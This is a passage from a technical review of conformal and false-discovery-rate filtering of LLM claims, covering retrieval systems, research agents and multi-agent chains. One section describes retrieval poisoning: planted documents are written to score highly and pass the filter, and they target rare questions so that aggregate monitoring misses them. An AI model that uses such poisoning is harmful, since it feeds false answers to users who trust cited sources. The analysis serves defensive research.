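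The labels may also reflect the model's misreadings of the documents, because in each experiment the same model rewrote the search queries, wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled those claims.

### Calibrating on the wrong answers

Chen and colleagues deliberately made the calibration and test answers differ. Their models wrote 601 biographies and answered about 1,000 mathematics problems from MATH and 1,000 search queries from Natural Questions. Each model received a reference text with each question: the person's Wikipedia page, background notes on the mathematics, or a relevant passage. Chen and colleagues assume that each reference is enough to answer its question, which separates filter failures from retrieval failures.

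A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, split the answers into claims and labelled them. On a sample of 200 claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5 and 77.0 percent of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73.0 percent of the time. The model is about as good a judge as either student. But because the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, a 95 percent success rate is hard to interpret.

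Larger scoring models were not reliably better on the measures that Chen and colleagues proposed to penalise empty answers. At the 95 percent target, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers about as well as one with 32 billion.

The small entailment models did very well on the biographies, but on mathematics, filtering with their scores kept fewer true claims than filtering with the language models' confidence scores. They may also save less computation than the reported factor of more than 100. Chen and colleagues estimate that a single call to gpt-oss-20b takes 29 times as much computation as a call to an entailment model, and a call to Qwen3-8B takes 67 times as much. The factor for gpt-oss-20b rises to about 147 if it scores each claim five times and the results are averaged, as in many of the tests.

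To test a change of model, answers from Qwen3-4B were filtered using two different calibration sets. One had 50 of Qwen's own answers, and the other had 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto. With the GPT-4 examples, the success rate could fall below the target, especially at high targets and most severely on mathematics. Some of the entailment scores still met the target, but many true claims were removed. Those scores no longer met the target when Llama-3.2-3B replaced Qwen, so a score that works after one change of model may fail after a different one.

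This test changed more than the model. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, while gpt-5-nano labelled the others, and GPT-4 wrote its answers without a reference text. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, but a developer who reuses a public calibration set would face all of them.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the filter still works on errors that were absent from its calibration data. They replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test answers with false ones, which they call distractors, but left the calibration answers unchanged. gpt-5-nano wrote the distractors by altering real claims, and a second check kept only those that the model judged it might have produced itself. Success rates dropped sharply as the share of distractors grew, and on mathematics the drop was already steep at 10 percent. Setting very high targets recovered some of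 the loss but removed most of the true claims.

Conformal factuality, which aims to leave no false claims in an answer, is especially sensitive to such changes. Suppose an answer has 20 true claims and false distractors replace two of them. If each distractor has a 20 percent chance of passing the filter, independently of the other, at least one passes in 36 percent of answers. If the filter also keeps 80 percent of the true claims, distractors make up only about 3 percent of all retained claims. A filter might therefore still meet a 10 percent FDR target, while conformal factuality would fail badly.

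The obvious remedy is to put distractors into the calibration set too. When the test answers contained 25 percent distractors, calibrating with 10 percent was still far too lenient, while calibrating with 25 or 50 percent brought the success rate up to the target. But the share of non-empty answers fell a lot, because the scores didn't separate distractors from true claims, so any safe threshold removed both. A developer would also have to know in advance how common such errors will be.

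### Reweighting the calibration answers

If only the mix of questions has changed, a developer can correct for it without labelling any new answers. The correction uses the density ratio,

r(x) = (how common x is among new questions) / (how common x is among calibration questions).

If the share of questions about famous people falls from 80 to 50 percent, each calibration answer about a famous person is weighted by the ratio of the new share to the old, 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. Each answer about an obscure person gets a weight of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, so it counts as much as four about famous people. The developer sorts the safe thresholds as usual and picks the lowest cut-off for which the thresholds at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new question, whose unknown safe threshold the method treats as infinitely high. If the ratios are exact, the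 filter again fails with probability at most α.

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. In this example, 100 calibration answers provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. If the new question is so unusual that its weight exceeds a share α of the total, no finite cut-off is high enough, so the filter removes every claim.

In practice, the ratios have to be estimated, usually by training a classifier to distinguish new questions from old ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this with numerical representations of the prompts, and warns that the ratios become highly unbalanced when the change is large. A few calibration answers can then determine the cut-off. The method therefore shrinks extreme weights, which makes the filter more useful but corrects less fully for the change.

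Noh and colleagues tested reweighting by calibrating MACI on easy medical questions and using it on hard ones. They sorted the answers into three groups by their risk of containing false claims. At an 80 percent target, the groups' success rates were 68, 65 and 77 percent without reweighting and 76, 84 and 75 percent with it. Two of the three groups still missed the target, and the riskiest group did slightly worse than without reweighting. Reweighting worked better at a 90 percent target, where the success rates were 93, 94 and 89 percent, but the share of claims kept in the middle group fell from 55 to 27 percent.

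### CoFact and questions that keep changing

Real topics drift constantly, so a single estimate of the ratios soon goes out of date. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the estimate after every question, without needing labels for the new answers. It runs several estimators in parallel, each restarted at a different interval (1, 2, 4, 8 or more questions). The short-lived estimators react quickly to change, while the long-lived ones are more accurate when little is changing. CoFact combines them, giving more weight to those that have recently performed well, and uses the result to reweight the calibration answers.

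The guarantee covers the average over a whole run of T questions. Let n be the number of calibration answers and V the total amount by which the distribution of questions and answers changes from one step to the next. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the proof shows that with high probability

|average failure rate − α| ≤ C × [max((V/T)^(1/3), 1/√T) + 1/√n],

where C is a constant. (The theorem itself states a faster rate, with a power of 2/3, but the proof supports only 1/3.) The gap shrinks to zero if the run is long, the calibration set is large and the changes are slow. For a single run the bound may not be informative. If the questions switch between two types every 45 questions or so, and each switch adds 1 to V, then V/T is about 0.022 and its cube root is 0.28, even before multiplying by C.

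CoFact did much better in experiments than this bound guarantees. Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of change over 2,000 questions, from gradual drift to sudden switches, with a target of 90 percent. The ranges in the table cover all four patterns.

| Method | Medical: success | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: success | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
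| Predicted thresholds (Cherian and colleagues) | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

The group guarantees of Cherian and colleagues evidently didn't protect their method here. Results can be meaningfully compared only within the table, because with the same 90 percent target and medical collection, a single threshold kept 91 percent of claims in these tests but 2 percent in those of Noh and colleagues.

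The more realistic test used WildChat+, 1,450 questions that real users had asked a chatbot. Language models selected questions that Wikipedia could answer and labelled the claims. Hu and colleagues calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half, so the test could reveal a real failure of exchangeability, unlike a random split. The fixed threshold stayed below the 90 percent target. CoFact also fell short over the first 50 questions, but came close to the target after about 150. A specialised medical service might need weeks to receive 150 questions, although a popular chatbot receives that many almost instantly.

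CoFact replaces exchangeability with other premises:

- Given the question and the answer, the chance that each claim is true stays the same. A claim about who holds an office can break this premise after an election.
- The density ratio has an upper limit, so the new questions and answers can't include kinds that never occur in the calibration population.
- The logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of the features that the developer chose.
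- After an initial period, the estimated ratios don't shrink towards zero for nearly all calibration answers.

Even if these premises hold, the failure rate can be well above its average for part of a run. A filter that fails for 5 percent of answers in the first half and 15 percent in the second half averages 10 percent overall.

Some assumption about how the questions change is unavoidable. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. They prove that if a developer knows only an upper limit on the density ratios, no amount of data is enough to certify both requirements in every case. Their method therefore assumes a particular structure for the change, and gives no guarantee when the evidence is too weak. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified 583 with the exact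 ratios but only eight with estimated ones. None of these guarantees was false. The method gave no guarantee when they calibrated it on one real set of questions, SQuAD, and applied it to another, NewsQA.

A system can also withhold answers to questions that look unlike the calibration set. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a system that translates instructions into formal logic gives each instruction a conformal p-value for how unusual it is and sends the most unusual ones to a person. Ordinary instructions are exchangeable with past ones, so the system wrongly sends at most a chosen share of them to a person. But the paper notes that no procedure with finite data can detect every input that differs from the calibration set.

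### Documents written to pass the filter

An attacker can deliberately change which documents are retrieved. *RAGuard* (2026) considers someone who can add documents to the collection but can't alter the model, the questions or the prompts. This is realistic for any collection that accepts outside contributions. In the attacks that *ShieldRAG* (2026) studies, a planted document must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer.

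A false claim from a document like this would also get a high Conformal-RAG score. Suppose a planted page repeats the user's question about Marrowby and then states that she was born in Trieste. If the page's similarity to both the question and the claim is 0.95, the claim scores 0.90, far above the 0.56 of the true claim about mosses. Raising the threshold would remove the true claims first. If the labels measure only whether the retrieved documents support a claim, the planted claim counts as correct. The distractors in Chen and colleagues' experiments were milder, because the scoring model still had an accurate reference text.

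Reweighting doesn't help, because users ask about botanists as often as before. A classifier that compares old and new questions finds no difference, so the weights stay the same. CoFact also uses the answers, but one of its premises fails whether its features are rough or detailed. If they describe an answer only roughly, for example by its topic and length, the poisoned answer looks like an ordinary one but is less likely to be true, which violates the first premise. If they are detailed enough to distinguish the poisoned answer, the calibration population contains nothing like it, and the density ratio has no upper limit.

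An attacker who learns how the score works can also rewrite a document until its claim passes the filter, whereas ordinary users don't choose their topics to defeat a threshold. Recalibrating on past attacks protects only against future attacks that resemble them.

A guarantee about averages also doesn't prevent targeted attacks. If an attacker poisons the documents for one question in 10,000, the bound from the start of this section rises from 10 percent to 10.009 percent, and a developer who monitors the overall error rate will see nothing unusual. Yet everyone who asks that question may receive the attacker's answer. Checking retained claims against a second collection that outsiders can't edit would make the attack harder, but true claims that appear only in the first collection would also fail.

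## Answers produced by agents over many steps

A misleading document does more damage when a system acts on what it reads. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next action. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple setup in which a deep research agent can only search, fetch a page or stop. When it stops, it writes a long report from everything it has collected. One wrong page near the start can influence every later search and many of the claims in the report.

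### A whole run as one case

This dependence within a run doesn't invalidate the guarantees by itself. As with retrieval, exchangeable tasks give exchangeable results if the developer freezes the whole system, including the agent's tools and stopping rule. Each run then counts as one case, along with any chance events in it, such as a search that times out. The developer can rank the safe thresholds of the final reports as usual, however many steps the agent took. Because the reports are long, a limit on the FDR is usually more practical than a ban on false claims.

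*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to locate the decisive error in a failed run, meaning the earliest error from which the agents couldn't recover. The method returns a stretch of consecutive steps that contains this error with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds even though the steps in a run depend heavily on each other, because the proof ranks only one number per run.

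### Memory, tools, retries and reuse

Many agents save notes after one task and read them before the next. If an agent wrongly notes during its third task that Marrowby was born in Trieste, it may repeat the error in every later report on Austrian botanists. Early runs with an empty memory therefore aren't exchangeable with later ones. The developer can fix this by loading the same saved memory before every task. If the agent is useful mainly because it remembers, the developer could instead treat each customer's whole series of tasks as one case, as long as the agent starts afresh with every customer. A calibration set of 99 cases then requires 99 customers.

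Unreliable tools are harmless if they are equally unreliable during calibration and use. Changes to websites are a bigger problem for agents than for systems that search once, because one altered page can change the agent's later steps. An agent that edits files or publishes pages can also change what its later runs find.

Developers often have an agent try again when the filter removes every claim, but the guarantee counts those empty answers as successes, so retrying can raise the share of answers with unsupported claims. In Rehman and Yeh's test of GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, most answers were empty, and only about 2 percent of all answers contained an unsupported claim. If the system had retried until something remained, and each retry had behaved like a new question, that figure would have been 11 percent.

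Calibrating on the loop's final output would account for retries, but that output depends on the threshold that calibration is supposed to set. The developer can instead fix the threshold inside the loop first, then calibrate a second filter on the reports the loop returns. Rerunning the loop at every candidate threshold would also work, but a stricter threshold can then make the output worse by triggering a retry that produces a different report. The developer would therefore need one of the methods that allow non-monotone losses.

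An agent may also filter its notes halfway through a run and reason from the ones it keeps. Limiting false notes to 10 percent doesn't guarantee the same limit for false claims in the report, since the agent may draw six conclusions from one false note and none from the others. If the note filter stays fixed, it is part of the agent, and a final filter calibrated on labelled reports still works. If the retained notes go into a store that later runs read, the memory problem returns.

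### Why guarantees for single steps don't combine

Calibrated confidence at each step of an agent's run does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated for both. If the steps depend on the same coin toss, the run succeeds half the time when both need heads, but never when one needs heads and the other needs tails. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25 percent, which is wrong in both cases.

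The range gets wider with more steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole run succeeds 36 percent of the time when the steps are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

P(run succeeds) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T),

where λₜ is the chance that step t fails after all earlier steps have succeeded. These chances are hard to estimate for late steps, because only runs without an earlier failure provide data. If λ is 5 percent throughout, only about 377 of 1,000 runs reach the 20th step without a failure. The formula also assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step, so it doesn't describe agents that retry.

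In experiments with ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that successful steps tended to occur in the same runs. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore underestimated the agents' reliability. Across the experiments, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Dividing an error budget

A developer who needs a check at every step can divide the permitted error among the steps. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of each step's chance of failing, regardless of how the failures depend on each other. A 5 percent limit divided equally among 20 steps allows 0.25 percent per step.

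The ranking argument requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. At α = 0.25 percent, this is 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399 cases, compared with 19 for a whole run at 5 percent. With exactly 399 cases, a single unlucky one would again determine the cut-off.

The developer needs even more labelled tasks in practice, because filtering the claims at one step changes what the agent does at the next. The developer therefore has to set the cut-off for each step before collecting calibration cases for the next. Using new tasks for each step keeps the cases exchangeable, but 20 steps then require 7,980 labelled tasks.

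Keeping the FDR of each step below a limit doesn't guarantee that the combined answer stays below it. Suppose an agent searches in two rounds. Each round usually adds one true claim, but in 10 percent of runs it adds 99 false ones instead, and this never happens in both rounds of the same run. Each round has an FDR of 10 percent. In 20 percent of runs, 99 of the 100 claims in the combined list are false, so the list has an FDR of 19.8 percent.

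### Controlling the FDR of a stream of claims

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule needs all the p-values at once, so it can't help an agent that has to act on each claim before the next one arrives. Online FDR control sets a limit for each p-value using only earlier decisions. In the method called LORD, from Javanmard and Montanari (2017), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, the developer starts with a small budget w₀ and earns an amount b₀ for every retained claim, where w₀ + b₀ is at most α. Each amount is spread over future claims with weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, which never increase and add up to 1. In one version of LORD, the filter keeps claim i if its p-value is at most

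αᵢ = w₀ × γᵢ + b₀ × (sum of γᵢ₋ₗ over all claims l retained before claim i).

Suppose the claims about Marrowby arrive one at a time. The target level is 0.10, w₀ and b₀ are both 0.05, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Claim | p-value | Limit | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Botanist | 0.004 | 0.025 | yes |
| 2. Born in 1871 | 0.009 | 0.038 | yes |
| 3. Born in Trieste (**false**) | 0.015 | 0.044 | yes |
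| 4. Studied in Vienna | 0.03 | 0.047 | yes |
| 5. Collected mosses | 0.06 | 0.048 | no |
| 6. Field guide in 1909 | 0.2 | 0.024 | no |
| 7. Medal (**false**) | 0.5 | 0.012 | no |
| 8. Died in 1940 | 0.8 | 0.006 | no |

LORD keeps four claims, one fewer than the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. This result depends heavily on the order of the claims. If the same claims arrived in reverse, the limits would shrink from the start and the filter would keep nothing. After five removals, the limit would be 0.0008. With 999 false calibration claims, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the filter could never keep another claim. Weights that shrink more slowly delay this problem but lower the limits at the start.

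The guarantee holds after any number of claims if the p-values of the false claims are independent of each other and of the other p-values. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, give a weaker condition for an earlier version of LORD, which controls the FDR at each discovery. Roughly,

P(the filter keeps claim i | earlier decisions) ≤ αᵢ if claim i is false.

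The relevant history here is when the filter last kept a claim. The claims it kept earlier must not make it more likely to keep a later false one.

An agent that acts on earlier results can easily violate this condition. Suppose the filter keeps the false claim that Marrowby was born in Trieste. The agent then searches for botanists from Trieste, finds a page about someone else and writes that Marrowby went to school in the city. The page fits the question well, so the new false claim scores highly. A false claim that passes 4 percent of the time overall might pass 40 percent after a related false claim has passed. Javanmard and Montanari point out that p-values become dependent when investigators choose hypotheses based on earlier decisions. Even without this feedback, the shared calibration set makes conformal p-values slightly dependent.

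Javanmard and Montanari's 2017 paper includes a stricter version of LORD that allows any dependence between the p-values. Its limits shrink as the total number of claims tested grows, and a new discovery doesn't restart the sequence. If the developer knows there will be eight claims and spreads the weights evenly, this version keeps Marrowby's profession and year of birth, the same two claims as the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. Each p-value still has to be valid on its own, which fails if the agent's searches make false claims look better than the false claims in the calibration set.

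A research agent that delivers one report at the end doesn't need online control. The developer can wait for the report and filter all its claims together, so the result doesn't depend on their order.

### Deciding when to stop

Some agents search until they are confident enough to answer. Calibrating separately after each search doesn't control the error rate of the final answer, because the agent chooses when to stop. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen et al., 2026) addresses this with a method called MiCP, which divides an error budget among the turns. MiCP outputs a set of possible answers. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set includes the correct answer if the model ever proposed it, and otherwise includes "Can't Answer".

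Stopping early does harm only when the correct answer hasn't appeared yet, so the budget gives more weight to turns where that is common:

(1 − c₁)α₁ + (1 − c₂)α₂ + (1 − c₃)α₃ ≤ (1 − c)α.

Here αₜ is the error allowance for turn t, cₜ is the share of questions still running at that turn that the model can answer, and c is the share for which the correct answer appears at any turn. If c is 0.70 and α is 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.03. If half of the questions are answerable at the first turn, an allowance of 3 percent for that turn uses up 0.015, or half of the total. The developer uses a separate set of questions to search for a good way to divide the total among turns.

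With 300 calibration questions and up to three turns, coverage was at or above the target in nearly all tests. With Qwen3.5-9B, the system needed 1.8 to 2.7 turns on average instead of three. But high coverage does not guarantee a low FDR. On MuSiQue, a collection of hard multi-step questions, the sets for this model contained 43 answers on average, so nearly all the answers were wrong even when the correct one was included.

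### When the agent's own behaviour changes

Developers often retrain an agent to be more useful, and the new version then takes different actions from the one that produced the calibration data. Conformal policy control, the main method of Prinster and colleagues, handles this kind of change. It starts with an old version known to be safe and a new version that may not be. A developer who has both models can calculate how much more likely the new one is to take any given action:

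ratio = P(new version takes the action) / P(old version takes the action).

Reweighting the old data by this ratio gives an estimate of the new version's risk. The method caps the ratio by rejecting some of the new version's proposed actions. Suppose the old agent relied on an anonymous forum in 2 percent of reports and the new one would do so in 10 percent. A cap of 2 would limit this to roughly 4 percent. Calibration sets the cap by starting near the old behaviour and loosening the cap only while the estimated risk stays within the target. Choosing the loosest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk the data happened to underestimate.

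This is an advantage over ordinary calibration, which assumes behaviour stays the same. Prinster and colleagues also prove a guarantee for several rounds in which the agent's choices affect the data it learns from. But the method assumes the environment doesn't change, so it doesn't cover new websites or poisoned documents. Outside users of a closed model usually can't calculate the ratios. Long runs are also difficult because the ratios multiply: if each of 20 actions is 1.2 times as likely under the new version, the whole run is 38 times as likely, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing data and designing molecules. For medical claims, they only calibrated a threshold on existing answers, so nobody knows how well the method would control false claims from a changing agent.

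### How false claims spread between agents

Many systems have several agents that read each other's output. An agent that receives a false claim may repeat it or correct it, and an agent that receives a correct claim may replace it with a false one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates separately how a message affects the receiver when the sender is right and when the sender is wrong. In systems of four small Qwen3 agents, this raised the ranking accuracy for errors in the final answer by about 0.05 over an established method. The resulting score comes with no guarantee, but a calibrated filter could use it.

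Passing text along a chain of agents doesn't necessarily make it worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, and scored the claims at each stage. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents evidently did more than remove errors. The hallucination score depends partly on how closely a claim resembles the facts in a reference list, so it isn't the share of false claims. Claims that resemble none of those facts get the worst possible rating on that part of the score, so a later agent could improve the score by dropping obscure claims, including true ones.

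In research systems, many errors arise when the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, puts the report together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports from one system, AI-Q, to the orchestrator. Most of these were citation errors. Agents that summarised a single document were much more reliable. These results favour filtering the final report, because a filter on the intermediate summaries would run before most of the errors exist.

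### Accuracy of research reports

Deep research reports contain many unsupported claims. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI checker rated 77 percent of the statements in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports as correct, compared with 76 percent for OpenAI's research agent, 61 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59 percent for Perplexity. It rated the rest as wrong or impossible to settle. All four systems date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

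If every claim not judged right counts as false, the scores must separate true claims from false ones well. To reach a pooled error rate of 10 percent on the Gemini reports, a filter must keep false claims at no more than 36 percent of the rate at which it keeps true ones. For the Perplexity reports, the limit is 16 percent.

Citations can make a report look more reliable than it is. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that the models scored lowest on factual accuracy. Accuracy also fell as the agents searched more. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from two benchmarks. In one, the cited page supported the claim 78 percent of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94 percent of the time for Claude with search. In the other,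 which used 100 tasks from real Perplexity users, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy. The benchmarks use different tasks and grading, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found research agents unreliable at revising reports over several turns, so asking an agent to fix its own report isn't a dependable remedy. A developer who allows revisions should filter the final version.

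As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a filter's claim-level FDR on deep research reports. *CONFIRM* (2026) comes fairly close, with a filter for claims that AI agents make about brain scans. In one comparison, the filter and a language model acting as judge each accepted 41 percent of supported claims, but the filter accepted 11 percent of unsupported claims and the judge accepted 21 percent. If half of the claims were unsupported, unsupported claims would make up 21 percent of those the filter accepted and 34 percent of those the judge accepted.

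Bahi and Masrur (2026) measured an FDR in *GridAnchor* for numerical claims that agents exchange while running a simulated power grid. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to conformal p-values. A discovery in their setup is a claim flagged as wrong, so a false discovery is a sound claim that the system flags. With a target of 10 percent, the measured FDR was 18.1 percent. The p-values worked well without injected errors, flagging 5.1 percent of sound claims at a 5 percent level. The excess over the FDR target may come from steps with an injected error, where one wrong number makes the sound numbers around it look inconsistent. The FDR guarantee also assumes independence, which Bahi and Masrur call an idealization because all the claims at one step describe the same grid.

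A convincing test on research reports would calibrate the filter on reports from one month and measure the FDR on reports from a later month, with the agent searching the live web throughout. The main obstacle would be the time needed to label claims. Gemini's reports averaged 87 statements, so labelling 99 calibration reports would take about 700 hours at the pace of the students who checked claims for *HalluHard*.
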